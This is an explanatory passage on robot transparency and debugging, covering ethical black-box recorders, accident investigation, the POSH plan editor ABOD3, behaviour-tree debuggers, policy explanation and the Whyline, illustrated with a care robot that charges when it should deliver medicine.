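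Felzmann and colleagues adapt Weller's analysis to robots and say that assistive robots require finer distinctions. The people involved with a healthcare robot may include the managers who chose it, the staff who work with it, relatives who decide whether a patient should use it, and the patient, who may have dementia.

### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, imagine a grandmother who has collapsed at home. Her robot was supposed to call for help if she fell, but the paramedics find it wandering aimlessly. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong, and the manufacturer might not have the tools to find out. Accident investigators ask what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again.

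To help investigators, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) propose in *The case for an ethical black box* that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that if a robot has a component for ethical reasoning, the recorder should also store that component's internal states, so that investigators can see why the robot made a wrong decision.

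Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a first draft of an open standard. They call the device "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy social robots without one. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's operation. When the storage is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. With a faulty battery sensor, part of the care robot's record at 8:00 might look like this:

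| Field in the draft | Required? | Care robot at 8:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the recorder's clock | Yes | 08:00:00 |
| Time on the robot's clock | Yes | 08:00:00 |
| Battery level | No | 12 |
| Motor positions, demanded and actual | No | No change |
| Decision code and reason | No | "Charge: battery reading under 20%" |
| Camera frame and microphone clip | No | The corridor outside the dock |

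The two clocks could be very useful to an engineer. If the care robot's clock ran forty minutes slow, she would see its 7:20 beside the recorder's 8:00. The motor fields would let her tell whether the robot decided to stay or tried to leave with a jammed wheel. But the draft makes the sensor readings and the decision optional, so a recorder that stored little more than the time would apparently comply, and an investigator would learn almost nothing from it.

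Overwriting also limits the time available to investigate a fault. If the care robot made a record at every check, storage for a million records would fill up in about 28 hours, and the evidence of a dose missed on Saturday morning would be gone by Monday.

Winfield and van Maris's group expect the recorder to help with debugging as well as investigating accidents. They also want it to help a robot answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that the robot's controller would then have to read the recorder, which breaks the one-way rule.

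RoboTIPS, the research project behind the draft standard, has built and tested model recorders for robots including the e-puck and MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). It has also staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer wore a powered frame on the upper body. Other volunteers investigated by interviewing the victim and the witnesses and considering their testimony alongside the recorder's data. Such an exercise can show whether the procedure is workable, but measuring what the recorder adds would require some investigators to work without its data.

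Winfield and Jirotka also consider the recorder essential for establishing accountability, but efforts to hold people accountable can interfere with learning from accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* describes how aviation keeps the two apart. Investigators of major accidents may use the information they collect only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. Airlines and hospitals apply a similar separation internally so that staff will speak openly. A technician who expects her employer to use the care robot's log against her has a reason to withhold information.

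If nobody establishes who was responsible for an error, the blame may fall on whoever was nearest. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for errors that were not entirely under their control. The care robot's log could clear a nurse by showing that the charging rule kept the robot in its dock, but it could not show whether anyone had a good reason to rank charging first. Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that justification, not simply explanation, should guide the governance of automated decisions. By that standard, the people who ranked the care robot's rules would have to defend the ranking.

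### The argument for debugging

The case for using transparency in debugging has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system's behaviour is compatible with several causes.
2. A record of its decision differs according to the cause.
3. People can read that record correctly.
4. So the record helps people find faults.

A flat battery, a faulty sensor or a faulty clock could each have kept the care robot in its dock, so watching the robot does not show which one did. But an engineer can also fit a battery that she knows is full. If the robot then leaves, the old battery was flat. If it stays, she can fit a sensor that she knows works, and if it still stays, she can suspect the clock. Provided there is only one fault, these two experiments separate the three causes without any record.

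Defenders of transparency therefore need to show that experiments on a faulty robot are often too slow, too risky or inconclusive. This is plausible for a sensor that misreads for ten minutes and then recovers, because the fault is gone by the time the engineer arrives. A fair test would let two groups of engineers experiment freely on the same faulty robots, give only one group the robots' records, and compare how often and how quickly each group found the faults.

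The claim about records fails whenever two causes leave the same one:

| Cause | Behaviour | Record at 8:00 | Voltmeter on the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery, with charging ranked first | In dock | 12%, medicine due, charge | Low |
| Faulty battery sensor | In dock | 12%, medicine due, charge | Nearly full |
| Clock fails to report medicine | In dock | 90%, medicine not due, wait | Nearly full |

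The record shows the clock fault, but it doesn't show whether the battery is flat or the sensor is faulty, because the recorder gets its battery reading from that sensor. To find out which, the engineer needs a voltmeter or earlier records that show a sudden drop in the reading. With a learned policy, the reason field might be empty.

Developers can test this premise without participants by planting one fault at a time and checking whether any two faults produce identical records, though this covers only the faults they thought to plant.

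A record can also contain everything an engineer needs and still mislead her. Its designers are unlikely to notice, because they already know what each line means. Weller cites a 1991 study in which people tapped a well-known tune on a table and greatly overestimated the chance that a listener would recognise it. Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, warn that oversimplifying a complex system can give people misplaced confidence. A test of the record should therefore compare people's diagnoses with known faults, as some experiments have done with descriptions of robots, rather than ask whether the record seemed clear. Weller suggests a harder test, in which each person explains the system to a newcomer, who is then tested.

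Even if all the premises are true, a badly chosen ranking will not stand out in the record. An engineer will recognise the mistake only if she knows that the medicine should have come first.

### When transparency has a cost

Wortham and Theodorou question whether the assumption behind debugging, that a system works better once people understand it, holds for companion robots. They suggest that people enjoy a robot's company partly because they think of it as having aims of its own. Someone who learned how the robot worked might think of it this way less and get less benefit from it. They acknowledge that television complicates the argument, since it provides a kind of company even though everyone knows it has no aims. They had not tested any of this when they wrote, and they expected to show that a robot could be both transparent and emotionally engaging.

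They also mention robots that keep a patient company while covertly monitoring the patient's well-being. A patient who does not know about the monitoring cannot consent to it. Felzmann and colleagues note that users may not realise that a robot is collecting and analysing their data.

The ethical black box raises a privacy problem. Its camera frames and microphone clips could help an investigator, but in a nursing home they might also capture a resident undressed or her conversation with a doctor. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* leaves open how to protect the data, what to record and how often. Weller advises releasing private information only to people who have already earned trust, whereas people usually hope that transparency will create trust.

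Weller warns, as do Farooq and Iqbal, that detailed explanations can also help people exploit a system. Anyone who knows the care robot's first rule can delay the medicine by putting a chair in front of the dock. But secrecy would not protect the robot for long, because a visitor could discover the trick by accident. Disclosure can also improve security. An outside reviewer who read the four rules might notice that the robot never alerts anyone when something blocks it, and the manufacturer could fix that before anyone exploited it.

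Accurate information can even leave everyone worse off. In one of Weller's examples, six cars cross a road network by two routes, three on each. Every route has one stretch where the delay is ten times the number of cars and another where it is 50 plus the number of cars, so each driver's delay is

$$10\cdot 3+(3+50)=83.$$

The drivers then learn of a road that links the two routes. Some take it, which puts four cars on each of the easily congested stretches and two on each of the others. Every driver's delay rises to

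$$10\cdot 4+(2+50)=92,$$

and no driver can improve it by switching routes alone. The lone care robot has no such problem, but a hospital full of robots that share corridors might.

### More than an explanation

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe the people they decide about more than transparency and explanation. They argue that it is often wrong to base important decisions, such as who gets a loan or parole, on a system whose rules even experts cannot work out. A common argument for this view is that decision-makers have a duty to disclose how they decide.

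Grant and colleagues think the duty to explain decisions covers too few cases. US lenders must tell rejected applicants which features of their applications mattered most, but employers have no similar legal duty to explain hiring decisions. Doctors often cannot explain how their diagnostic methods work, and the philosopher Alex London argues that they have no obligation to explain this to patients.

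Their alternative starts with a judge who decides bail by flipping a coin. She can be entirely open about the coin and still wrong the defendant, because she has not given him due consideration. To give him that, she would need a procedure that responds appropriately to his moral claims on how she decides.

Part of this duty is to consider the relevant evidence. Grant and colleagues imagine a defendant whose past crimes resulted from a brain tumour that surgeons have since removed. A risk-scoring program with no input for tumours would rate him as dangerous, and a judge who relied on the score alone would ignore the neurologist's testimony. Decision-makers also have to set some evidence aside. Amazon abandoned a recruitment program after discovering that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Faults like these are hard to rule out when nobody can read a program's rules, so decision-makers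 have a reason to prefer a program they can read.

Who makes the decision also matters. Suppose a court sent its jurors home and instead ran computer models that predicted perfectly how each juror would vote, using the same rules of inference and decision as the juror. Grant and colleagues think this would wrong the defendant even if he could read a full account of the models' "deliberations", because no fellow citizen would have taken responsibility for the verdict. Making the models easier to interpret would not solve that problem.

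People can be opaque too, and are often biased or unable to explain their decisions. Grant and colleagues accept much of this objection, but answer that decision-makers often have a third option, a simple model with readable rules. They cite research in which such models often predict about as well as opaque ones and better than human experts. This part of their case depends on that research. If an opaque system proved much more accurate in practice, the duty to get people's cases right would count in its favour, and Grant and colleagues allow that other considerations can outweigh theirs.

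Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, are more sceptical. They argue that a general right to an explanation is either superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what people want from it. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare to support a right. Much of this does not affect Grant and colleagues' argument, which concerns how people make decisions, not only what they disclose afterwards.

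Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for others in similar areas of policy. This is closer to the double-standards objection. Grant and colleagues could reply with their jury example. Secrecy may protect human jurors from manipulation, but that reason for secrecy does not apply to a computer model, so a court could fairly demand more openness about the model.

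The care robot's rules fit on a card that anyone can read, but they give a vitamin tablet and a dose of insulin the same priority. A diabetic resident may wait forty minutes for her insulin while the robot's battery charges. A card on her door would explain the delay, but somebody would have to change the rules to give her due consideration.

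## Editors that show a robot's plan and its decisions as they happen

A decision editor, usually called a plan editor in robotics papers, displays the conditions under which a system chooses each action and lets a developer change them. For example, a developer could use one to find the rules that make a care robot put charging ahead of insulin, reverse that priority and check that the new version works. Some of these editors also connect to a running robot and highlight the rule it is using, so the developer can watch its decisions and movements together.

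### The parts of a POSH plan

One such editor, ABOD3 from the University of Bath, displays reactive plans in the Parallel-rooted, Ordered, Slip-stack Hierarchical (POSH) format.

*Instinct* (Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson, 2019) describes a POSH plan as a tree. Its root is a drive collection, which holds the robot's drives, or broad concerns such as avoiding collisions. Each drive has a priority and a releaser (or trigger), the set of conditions that allow it to run. These conditions test senses, such as the battery reading. On every cycle, the planner (the program that runs the plan) gives control to the highest-priority drive whose conditions are met.

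The care robot's four rules translate directly into four drives:

| Drive, highest priority first | Releaser | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collision | Obstacle within 0.3 m | Stop |
| Recharge | Battery reading under 20% | Charge in the dock |
| Deliver | Medicine due | Deliver the medicine |
| Wait | None, so always ready | Wait in the dock |

An action returns success, failure or "in progress". After the planner starts a long delivery down the corridor, the action returns "in progress" at each check, so the planner can keep working and switch to Avoid collision within a tenth of a second of an obstacle coming too close.

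The care robot's rules treat delivery as a single action, but a real program would break it into steps. POSH groups such steps into a competence, a small prioritised set with one goal. A delivery competence might have three steps: finish if the resident has the medicine, hand it over if the robot is at her door, and otherwise drive to the door. Each step can fail a set number of times before the planner ignores it for the rest of the cycle. The care robot would need more senses to run this competence, because none of its three inputs gives its location.

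Ranking the steps makes their conditions easier to write. *POSH Tools for Game Agent Development by Students and Non-Programmers* (Brom, Gemrot and colleagues, 2006) explains that each condition only has to test whether a step is possible, not whether it is the best choice. If a step closer to the goal were possible, the planner would already have chosen it.

The remaining part, an action pattern, is a fixed sequence of actions, such as sounding a chime and then opening the medicine tray. The planner ignores the conditions immediately above the pattern while it runs. Wortham and colleagues therefore do not intend action patterns for long-running actions, since the robot could continue after its reason for starting had disappeared.

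### A planner that reports each step

Instinct is a planner that Wortham and colleagues wrote for cheap hardware. It runs on their small robot R5, whose 8 KB of working memory can hold a plan of up to 255 elements.

As it runs, Instinct reports which senses it checks, which elements it executes, and whether each element succeeded, failed, hit an error or is still in progress. R5 sends these reports over wifi to a server, which replaces the elements' ID numbers with readable names and saves the result to disk. The server can also send R5 a changed plan while the robot is running.

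Instinct can add some slack to a condition, so a care robot could keep charging past 20% rather than set off with the medicine and turn back at 19%. Instinct can also change a drive's priority during a run. Wortham and colleagues give the example of a recharging drive with medium priority. It sends the robot home at 50% charge if nothing important is happening, and becomes the top priority at 10%. The current order of such drives would depend on the battery level at that moment, so a developer could not read it from the plan alone and would have more use for a live display.

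Wortham and colleagues used Instinct's reports to find at least one real fault. R5 sometimes drove into an obstacle that it should have avoided, and they could not easily reproduce the problem. They watched the robot and its live trace together when it happened, and quickly isolated the cause, an interaction between two drives. This is useful evidence because intermittent faults are hard to find by experimenting on the robot. But the researchers had also built the planner, and they do not estimate how long the search would have taken without the trace.

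### From ABODE to ABOD3

Before ABOD3, developers could edit POSH plans in an older program called ABODE. Brom and colleagues offered it, with other tools, to undergraduates in Prague and to graduate-level researchers in the social and behavioural sciences in Bath. ABODE displayed the plan as a diagram, so developers did not have to write POSH code by hand. According to Theodorou and colleagues, with a robust planner this left only mistakes in the plan's logic. For example, a developer could still rank charging above medicine even though the editor prevented syntax errors such as a missing bracket.

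Testing a change was slow. The developer saved the plan in ABODE, imported it into the planner and ran it. She then worked out what had happened, usually from log files, and returned to ABODE to correct the plan. Theodorou and colleagues say a complex agent could require many cycles of this. An engineer who wanted to compare charging thresholds of 15%, 20% and 25% for the care robot would have to go through the cycle three times.

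A reactive planner may also make thousands of calls a minute to the elements of its plan, so each round could produce a long log to read.

In ABOD3's diagram of the plan, an element flashes when the planner calls it and glows more brightly the more often the planner has called it recently. When the calls stop, the element fades over an interval the user sets. ABOD3 also displays sense readings and progress towards a goal.

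On the care robot, ten flashes a second on Recharge would look like a steady glow. If the battery reading fluctuated around 20%, both Recharge and Deliver would glow as the robot repeatedly set off and turned back. In *Robots That Make Sense*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019) consider the display useful for this kind of fault, in which two parts of a system keep triggering and interfering with each other.

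The engineer has to choose the fading interval carefully. If elements fade in one second, she may glance away and miss a drive that ran for a tenth of a second. If they take a minute to fade, two drives that ran 50 seconds apart will glow together and may seem to be competing. She can check the exact times in the recorded log.

ABOD3 can play such a log beside a video of the robot, using the times in the log to match the two (Theodorou, 2017, *ABOD3*). This could help an engineer find the cause of a problem when it lies outside the plan. If the care robot's battery reading fell from 81% to 15% just as the video showed the robot bumping into its dock, she would suspect a loose connection.

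Users can also hide parts of the plan. An engineer working on deliveries could hide everything under the other three drives, and a nurse could view only the drives.

In 2017, ABOD3 was still in development, though researchers had already used an early version in experiments with people watching R5. It already had live highlighting, sense readings, hidden subtrees and video. Theodorou and colleagues planned to add new editing views, a fast-forward control for recorded logs, and breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen step. They also planned to invite the public to test ABOD3.

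By 2019, ABOD3 could also read a third plan format, UN-POSH, and save a user's layout. Rotsidis and colleagues don't mention breakpoints or fast-forward in their description of the desktop program. They focused on ABOD3-AR, a version for Android phones that does not require a computer and screen beside the robot. The user points the phone's camera at the robot and marks it with a yellow rectangle. The app tracks the robot in the camera image and draws its plan next to it.

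Because phone screens are small, ABOD3-AR starts by showing only the high-level elements of the plan, with the drives in order of priority. Tapping an element opens the part of the plan below it and hides the rest, and experts can switch on the raw text from the server. Several phones can connect at once, so a nurse could look at a care robot's drives while an engineer read the raw data. In 2019, the app worked only with Instinct. Rotsidis and colleagues also tested it on members of the public, mainly to see how it changed their impressions of R5.

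### Diagnosing the care robot

At 8:00 one morning, medicine is due but the care robot is sitting in its dock. An engineer opens a live display that works like ABOD3's and shows the robot's four drives.

1. She looks for the active drive. Recharge is glowing, so the robot is not waiting for medicine to fall due, and it is not trying to leave with a jammed wheel.
2. She reads the sense that released the drive. The battery reading is 15%, which is under 20%, so the planner has applied the charging rule correctly.
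3. She tests the battery itself. Her meter shows 80% charge, so the reading is wrong. The fault is in the sensor and not in the plan.
4. She replaces the sensor and watches the display. The reading changes to 80%, Recharge fades, Deliver lights up and the robot leaves with the medicine.

The display, like the robot's log, gets its battery reading from the faulty sensor, so the engineer still needed her meter. After replacing the sensor, she watched the display to check her diagnosis. If the reading had stayed at 15%, she would have suspected the wiring or the code that converts the sensor's signal into a percentage.

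The other two causes would have given her these displays:

| | Faulty sensor | Flat battery, charging ranked first | Faulty clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collision | Dark | Dark | Dark |
| Recharge | Glowing | Glowing | Dark |
| Deliver | Dark | Dark | Dark |
| Wait | Dark | Dark | Glowing |
| Battery reading | 15% | 15% | 80% |
| Medicine due | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineer's meter (not on the display) | 80% | 15% | 80% |

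If the clock is faulty, the engineer can see at once that Wait is glowing and that the program has no medicine due, although her watch shows 8:00. She can then check the clock and its schedule without checking the battery.

If the engineer's meter also shows a flat battery, she can stop testing the sensor and look at the plan, where Recharge is above Deliver. The nursing home has to decide whether that order is right. If it isn't, she could use changing priorities, as Instinct does, so that Recharge outranks Deliver only when the battery is below 10%. The robot would then deliver at 15%, and she would have to test whether it could still get back to its charger.

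A display can easily leave out the row for medicine, because the planner stops at the first drive that fits and never tests whether medicine is due while Recharge is active. If the display received only the inputs the planner had tested, it would have no current value for the clock. The care robot's log records all three inputs at every check, so its display can include the clock, and the engineer would notice if the clock and the sensor had both failed.

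Collett and MacDonald (2010), in *An Augmented Reality Debugging System for Mobile Robot Software Engineers*, argue more generally for this approach. They describe debugging as a process of elimination, in which a wrong first guess can waste a great deal of effort. They think the most important data to display are the data the program uses to make decisions. With these, a developer can tell whether a failure comes from bad input, bad decision logic or the robot's hardware. The faulty sensor and clock both give the care robot bad input, and the badly chosen priorities are bad logic. If the hardware had failed, for example because a wheel had jammed, Deliver would be glowing, with its action still in progress, while the robot stood still.

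Their own system draws the robot's data over a live camera view of its surroundings. A developer can then see, for example, that the laser scanner has placed a wall on the wrong side of the room, an error she could easily miss in the laser readings alone. A camera can't show a battery's charge, though, so the care robot's engineer would still need her meter.

### Behaviour trees in robots and games

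Many robots and game characters run on behaviour trees, which are similar to POSH plans. The program runs through the tree repeatedly from its root. The leaves are conditions and actions, which return success, failure or "running", and these results determine what the nodes above them do next. A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, while a fallback node tries them in order until one succeeds. As a behaviour tree, the care robot's plan would be a fallback with four branches. The second would be a sequence that checks whether the battery reading is under 20% and, if it is, charges the robot.

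Robot developers often use behaviour trees with ROS 2, a collection of open-source robot software, and its navigation system, Nav2. Nav2's *Groot Tutorials* cover a graphical editor called Groot and its newer version, Groot2. According to Nav2's *Groot2* guide, a developer who wants to edit a tree first loads a file that lists Nav2's node types. She then opens the tree, drags nodes into place, connects them, and saves a file for the robot to use next time. Editing in ABODE follows much the same cycle.

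Groot2 can also monitor a running tree if the robot's program includes code for the connection. In an example from ROS, Groot2 fetches the tree and then repeatedly requests the status of its nodes. The program also saves status changes to log files that Groot2 can open. These files are better for finding very brief events, because a node could start and finish between two of Groot2's requests.

Groot2 has the breakpoints that ABOD3's developers were still planning in 2017. Groot2's developer announced in a 2022 review of the project, *BehaviorTree.CPP*, that breakpoints were coming, along with fault injection, which is deliberately making part of a system fail. The software documentation by Faconti (2025) includes a function that releases a breakpoint and takes a result for the node as one of its inputs. An engineer could use fault injection to see what the care robot does when charging fails,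 without damaging the charger.

Breakpoints need care on a moving robot because the robot and its surroundings can keep moving while the program is paused. If an engineer put one on the care robot's Stop action, the wheels could keep turning while the planner was paused. She would need to raise the robot off the floor or have a separate way to stop it. A game engine can pause the whole game world at once.

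Other ROS 2 tools do only part of this. *Nav2 BT Editor* displays and edits trees but never connects to a robot, and its developer warns that it does not replace testing in Nav2. *AutoAPMS Studio*, which students at the Technical University of Darmstadt built, edits trees in a web browser and can send them to a robot. The developer of *Groot1Publisher* wrote it to monitor current trees in the original Groot, partly because the original Groot is completely free.

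Some of these tools have to be set up in advance. bt_tools can display a running tree in a browser, but it needs a type of log file that Nav2 did not support when its documentation was written, so an engineer who arrived after the failure might have nothing to load. By contrast, py_trees, a Python library for behaviour trees, has ROS tutorials that show how to switch on live snapshots of a tree with a few commands while the program is running.

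Games have had similar displays for years, and their designers chose different information to emphasise:

| Editor | What it shows during a run | Other help with debugging |
|---|---|---|
| ABOD3 | Recent calls, sense readings, progress towards a goal | Recorded logs beside video |
| Groot2 | The status of each node | Breakpoints and saved logs |
| Behavior Designer, for Unity games | The running path in green, with marks for success and failure | Breakpoints and watched values |
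| Unity Behavior | Status icons on each node | A menu of characters to watch |
| CRYENGINE | Active branches, variables and recent events | Logs of every frame |

Opsive, which makes Behavior Designer, advises developers to find the first task whose result differs from what they expected. The advice suits the care robot. An engineer who knew that the robot had charged all night would expect the low-battery test to fail, and would stop at the mark showing that it had succeeded. ABOD3's glow would show her that Recharge was active, but she would have to notice herself that this was odd.

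A game may have dozens of characters running the same plan, so the developer also has to choose which one to watch. According to Unity's *Debug the agent in real time during Play mode*, she selects it from a menu. In CRYENGINE's development kit, she presses a key to select the character nearest the camera. CRYENGINE's *Modular Behavior Tree Debugging* describes a display with a line number beside each active branch, so she can find that branch in the tree's source file. A hospital with a fleet of care robots would need a similar way to choose which robot to watch.

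### What a live display can miss

Large plans are hard to fit on a screen. On a desktop computer, Instinct can run plans with up to 65,535 elements, but even R5's much smaller plan is illegible when Wortham and colleagues print it on one page. Hiding subtrees saves space but can also hide the fault. Simplifying the plan may work better. Brom and colleagues describe a plan for a character that plays capture the flag, one of the most intricate POSH plans anyone had written. They concluded that some of its complexity was unnecessary because it only served to discard outdated memories.

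Monitoring can also change the behaviour that the engineer is trying to observe. R5 can sustain 20 planning cycles a second when Instinct reports every event over wifi, and up to 40 with fewer reports. At 20 checks a second, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 5 cm between checks instead of 2.5 cm, so it might hit a chair only when somebody is monitoring it. A fault that depends on timing may also disappear when the engineer connects her display. Wortham and colleagues generally ran R5 at 8 cycles a second in their experiments, well within the limit for full reporting. The care robot's 10 checks a second would be within it too. If a robot has capacity to spare, its developers can avoid the problem by leaving full reporting on all the time.

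Some faults are in parts of the robot that the plan does not describe. An engineer can see from the display that the Deliver action is still in progress, but not that a motor is overheating or that a camera driver has stopped sending pictures. To find such faults, she needs a tool that shows lower-level data, such as NUbugger, which researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia built for their robots. Annable, Budden and Mendes argue in *NUbugger* that robot software has become so complex that developers can now hardly infer low-level coding errors from a robot's overall behaviour. A plan display has a similar weakness, since it shows only the effects of such errors on the plan's senses and actions.

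A live display also shows only what happened in one run. The engineer can work out in her head that the care robot, with its four rules, would have left its dock at a reading of 21%. For a plan with 255 elements and priorities that change during the run, she would have to test the different reading on the robot or use a tool that computes the answer.

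## Asking a system when it will act and why it did not

Software that computes answers to engineers' questions is most useful for long plans and for learned policies, which have no rules to display.

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes such software for people who work alongside robots. Hayes and Shah point out that a co-worker may learn nothing useful about a robot's behaviour from reading its control code, particularly when statistical methods produced the policy. Their system generates descriptions of the policy and answers general and targeted questions. For the care robot, these might be "When do you deliver?", "What do you do when the battery reads low?" and "Why didn't you deliver?"

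They demonstrated it on three types of controller. The first used hand-written conditional logic, like the care robot's rules. The second used tabular reinforcement learning, which keeps a table of values for each action in each state, and the third used deep reinforcement learning, which relies on a neural network. The method works on all three because it requires only the action that the controller takes in each state.

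### Eight states and four answers

The software builds a model from the states and actions it observes while the robot works. It describes each state with predicates, statements that are either true or false. To answer a question about an action, it collects the descriptions of every state in which the robot takes that action, reduces them to a short logical formula and turns the formula into a sentence.

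The care robot needs three predicates: there is an obstacle within 0.3 m (O), the battery reads under 20% (B), and medicine is due (M). They combine in eight ways:

| O: obstacle | B: battery reads low | M: medicine due | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stop |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stop |
| Yes | No | No | Stop |
| No | Yes | Yes | Charge |
| No | Yes | No | Charge |
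| No | No | Yes | Deliver |
| No | No | No | Wait |

The robot charges in two of these states, which differ only in whether medicine is due. Since it charges either way, the formula can leave M out. With $\neg$ for "not", $\land$ for "and" and $\lor$ for "or",

$$(\neg O \land B \land M)\lor(\neg O \land B \land \neg M)=\neg O \land B.$$

Merging descriptions that differ in one predicate is also the main step of the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard way to simplify logic circuits. Repeating this merging step on the four stopping states removes B and then M, which leaves only O. Delivering and waiting have one state each, so there is nothing to merge.

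| Question | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When do you stop? | $O$ | When there is an obstacle. |
| When do you charge? | $\neg O \land B$ | When there is no obstacle and the battery reads low. |
| When do you deliver? | $\neg O \land \neg B \land M$ | When there is no obstacle, the battery does not read low and medicine is due. |
| When do you wait? | $\neg O \land \neg B \land \neg M$ | When there is no obstacle, the battery does not read low and no medicine is due. |

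These answers combine conditions from several rules. The care robot's third rule is only "If medicine is due, deliver it", and the other two conditions for delivery come from the rules above it. An engineer reading a long plan would have to collect such conditions from every higher-priority rule and could easily miss one.

### Why didn't you deliver at 8:00?

At 8:00 there is no obstacle, the battery reads low and medicine is due. To explain why the robot didn't deliver, the software looks for the nearest state in which it does, meaning the one that differs in the fewest predicates. The care robot delivers in only one state, and the two descriptions differ only in B:

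| | O | B | M | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at 8:00 | No | Yes | Yes | Charge |
| Nearest delivering state | No | No | Yes | Deliver |

The answer is "Because the battery read low. I deliver when there is no obstacle, the battery does not read low and medicine is due."

When several states lead to the same action, comparing the current state with the nearest of them keeps irrelevant conditions out of the answer. Suppose the robot is out delivering and a nurse asks why it isn't charging. The robot charges in two states, one with medicine due and one without. The first differs from the current state only in the battery reading, so comparing the two gives the right answer, that the battery does not read low. Comparing with the second would add that medicine is due, which doesn't affect whether the robot charges.

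This kind of comparison can also reveal two faults at once. If the battery sensor reads low and the clock has also failed, the state at 8:00 differs from the delivering state in both B and M. The answer then lists both conditions, so an engineer can see that replacing the sensor alone will not make the robot leave. This works only if the software has a current value for M even while the battery reads low.

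The system gives the same answer whether the battery is flat or the sensor is faulty, because its descriptions of states include the battery's reading but not its actual charge. An engineer still needs a voltmeter to check whether the reading was true.

*Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2024) distinguishes between contrastive and counterfactual questions. A contrastive question, such as "Why did you charge instead of delivering?", gives the actual outcome and an alternative, and asks what made the difference. A counterfactual or what-if question, such as "What would you do if the battery did not read low?", gives the difference and asks for the outcome. The software can answer this second example by changing B from yes to no in the state at 8:00 and looking up the action, which is to deliver.

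That answer covers a single check of the rules. To find out whether the robot would turn back on the way, the engineer would have to simulate the whole trip, including how fast the battery drains.

Winikoff also cites social science evidence that people tend to ask contrastive questions, although they sometimes leave out the alternative. A nurse who asks "Why are you in the dock?" at 8:00 almost certainly means "instead of delivering", and the software would need to infer this. If it compared charging with waiting rather than with delivering, its answer would mention the low battery reading but omit any second fault in the clock.

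### Working backwards from a program's output

The eight-state table describes what the care robot does in general, but a developer often wants to know what caused one particular result. Ko and Myers built the Whyline for this purpose. It lets programmers choose "why did" and "why didn't" questions about a program's output from a menu, and answers them by working backwards through a record of the program's run.

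*Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes the first version, which was for Alice, a programming environment for interactive 3D worlds. Ko and Myers's earlier studies of Alice programmers had found that half of all errors came from false assumptions the programmers made while debugging another error, and that 68% of their questions were about why something didn't happen.

One participant, called Ellen, was making a Pac-Man game and expected Pac to shrink when the ghost touched him. When he didn't, she asked the Whyline why not, and it displayed the condition that had prevented it. Pac had already eaten the big dot, after which he was not supposed to shrink. Ellen had misunderstood what had just happened in the game, and without the answer she might have looked for an error in a correct program.

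Ko and Myers describe three possible types of answer, which also fit a nurse's question about why the care robot didn't deliver:

- **The assumption is false.** The robot did deliver, at 7:58, before the nurse came on duty.
- **The outcome is fixed.** Nobody connected the medicine schedule to the clock, so the robot can never deliver.
- **A chain of events led to the outcome.** The battery read 12%, the charging condition was therefore true, and the planner never reached the medicine rule.

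The eight-state table cannot supply the first answer, because it contains no history.

Ko and Myers tested the Whyline by giving five people 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game with it and comparing them with four people from an earlier study who had built the same game without it. Six identical debugging problems occurred in both groups. For example, one person in each group tried to shrink Pac to size zero, which Alice ignores. Finding the cause took 330 seconds without the Whyline and 38 seconds with it. All six problems together took 934 seconds without the Whyline and 120 with it, and Ko and Myers report an average reduction by a factor of 7.8. People with the Whyline also completed more of the game's six tasks, averaging 3.2 compared with 2.25.

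Such a large difference is hard to dismiss, but the comparison is weak. The two groups took part in separate studies, the comparison for each of the six problems involves only one person from each group, and the researchers improved the Whyline between sessions. The first participant used a version without "why didn't" questions and called it useless.

Ko and Myers later ran a better-controlled experiment, reported in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009), after rebuilding the tool for Java, a language that professional developers use. Twenty master's students in software engineering investigated two real bug reports from ArgoUML, a design program with 150,000 lines of code. Ten had the Whyline, and the other ten had the same interface with conventional debugging tools, which let them pause the program at chosen lines and step through it. Each person had up to 30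 minutes per task.

| Task | Succeeded with the Whyline | Succeeded without it | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a checkbox that does nothing | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | About twice as fast with the Whyline |
| Find out why a list omits a class with a duplicate name | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | No difference |

The control group mostly searched the code for likely words, a poor strategy for the first task because the checkbox's label was in a separate compressed file. Whyline users could click on the checkbox and ask where it came from. The experiment is good evidence that starting from the output helps people find the relevant code in a large, unfamiliar program. It is weaker evidence that this helps developers who know their own code. Also, neither group could edit the program to try things out, as developers often do.

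The students hardly used "why didn't" questions, unlike the earlier Alice programmers. Some answers took up to a minute to compute, which frustrated the people who asked. Ko and Myers could not tell whether the others were avoiding the delay, had overlooked the questions or did not need them for these tasks.

Even after finding the faulty code for the second task, participants needed considerable time to understand what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers attribute this to the tool, which had no information about what the program was supposed to do. Similarly, an engineer who worked back from the care robot's undelivered medicine would find the charging rule but would not learn whether that rule should come first.

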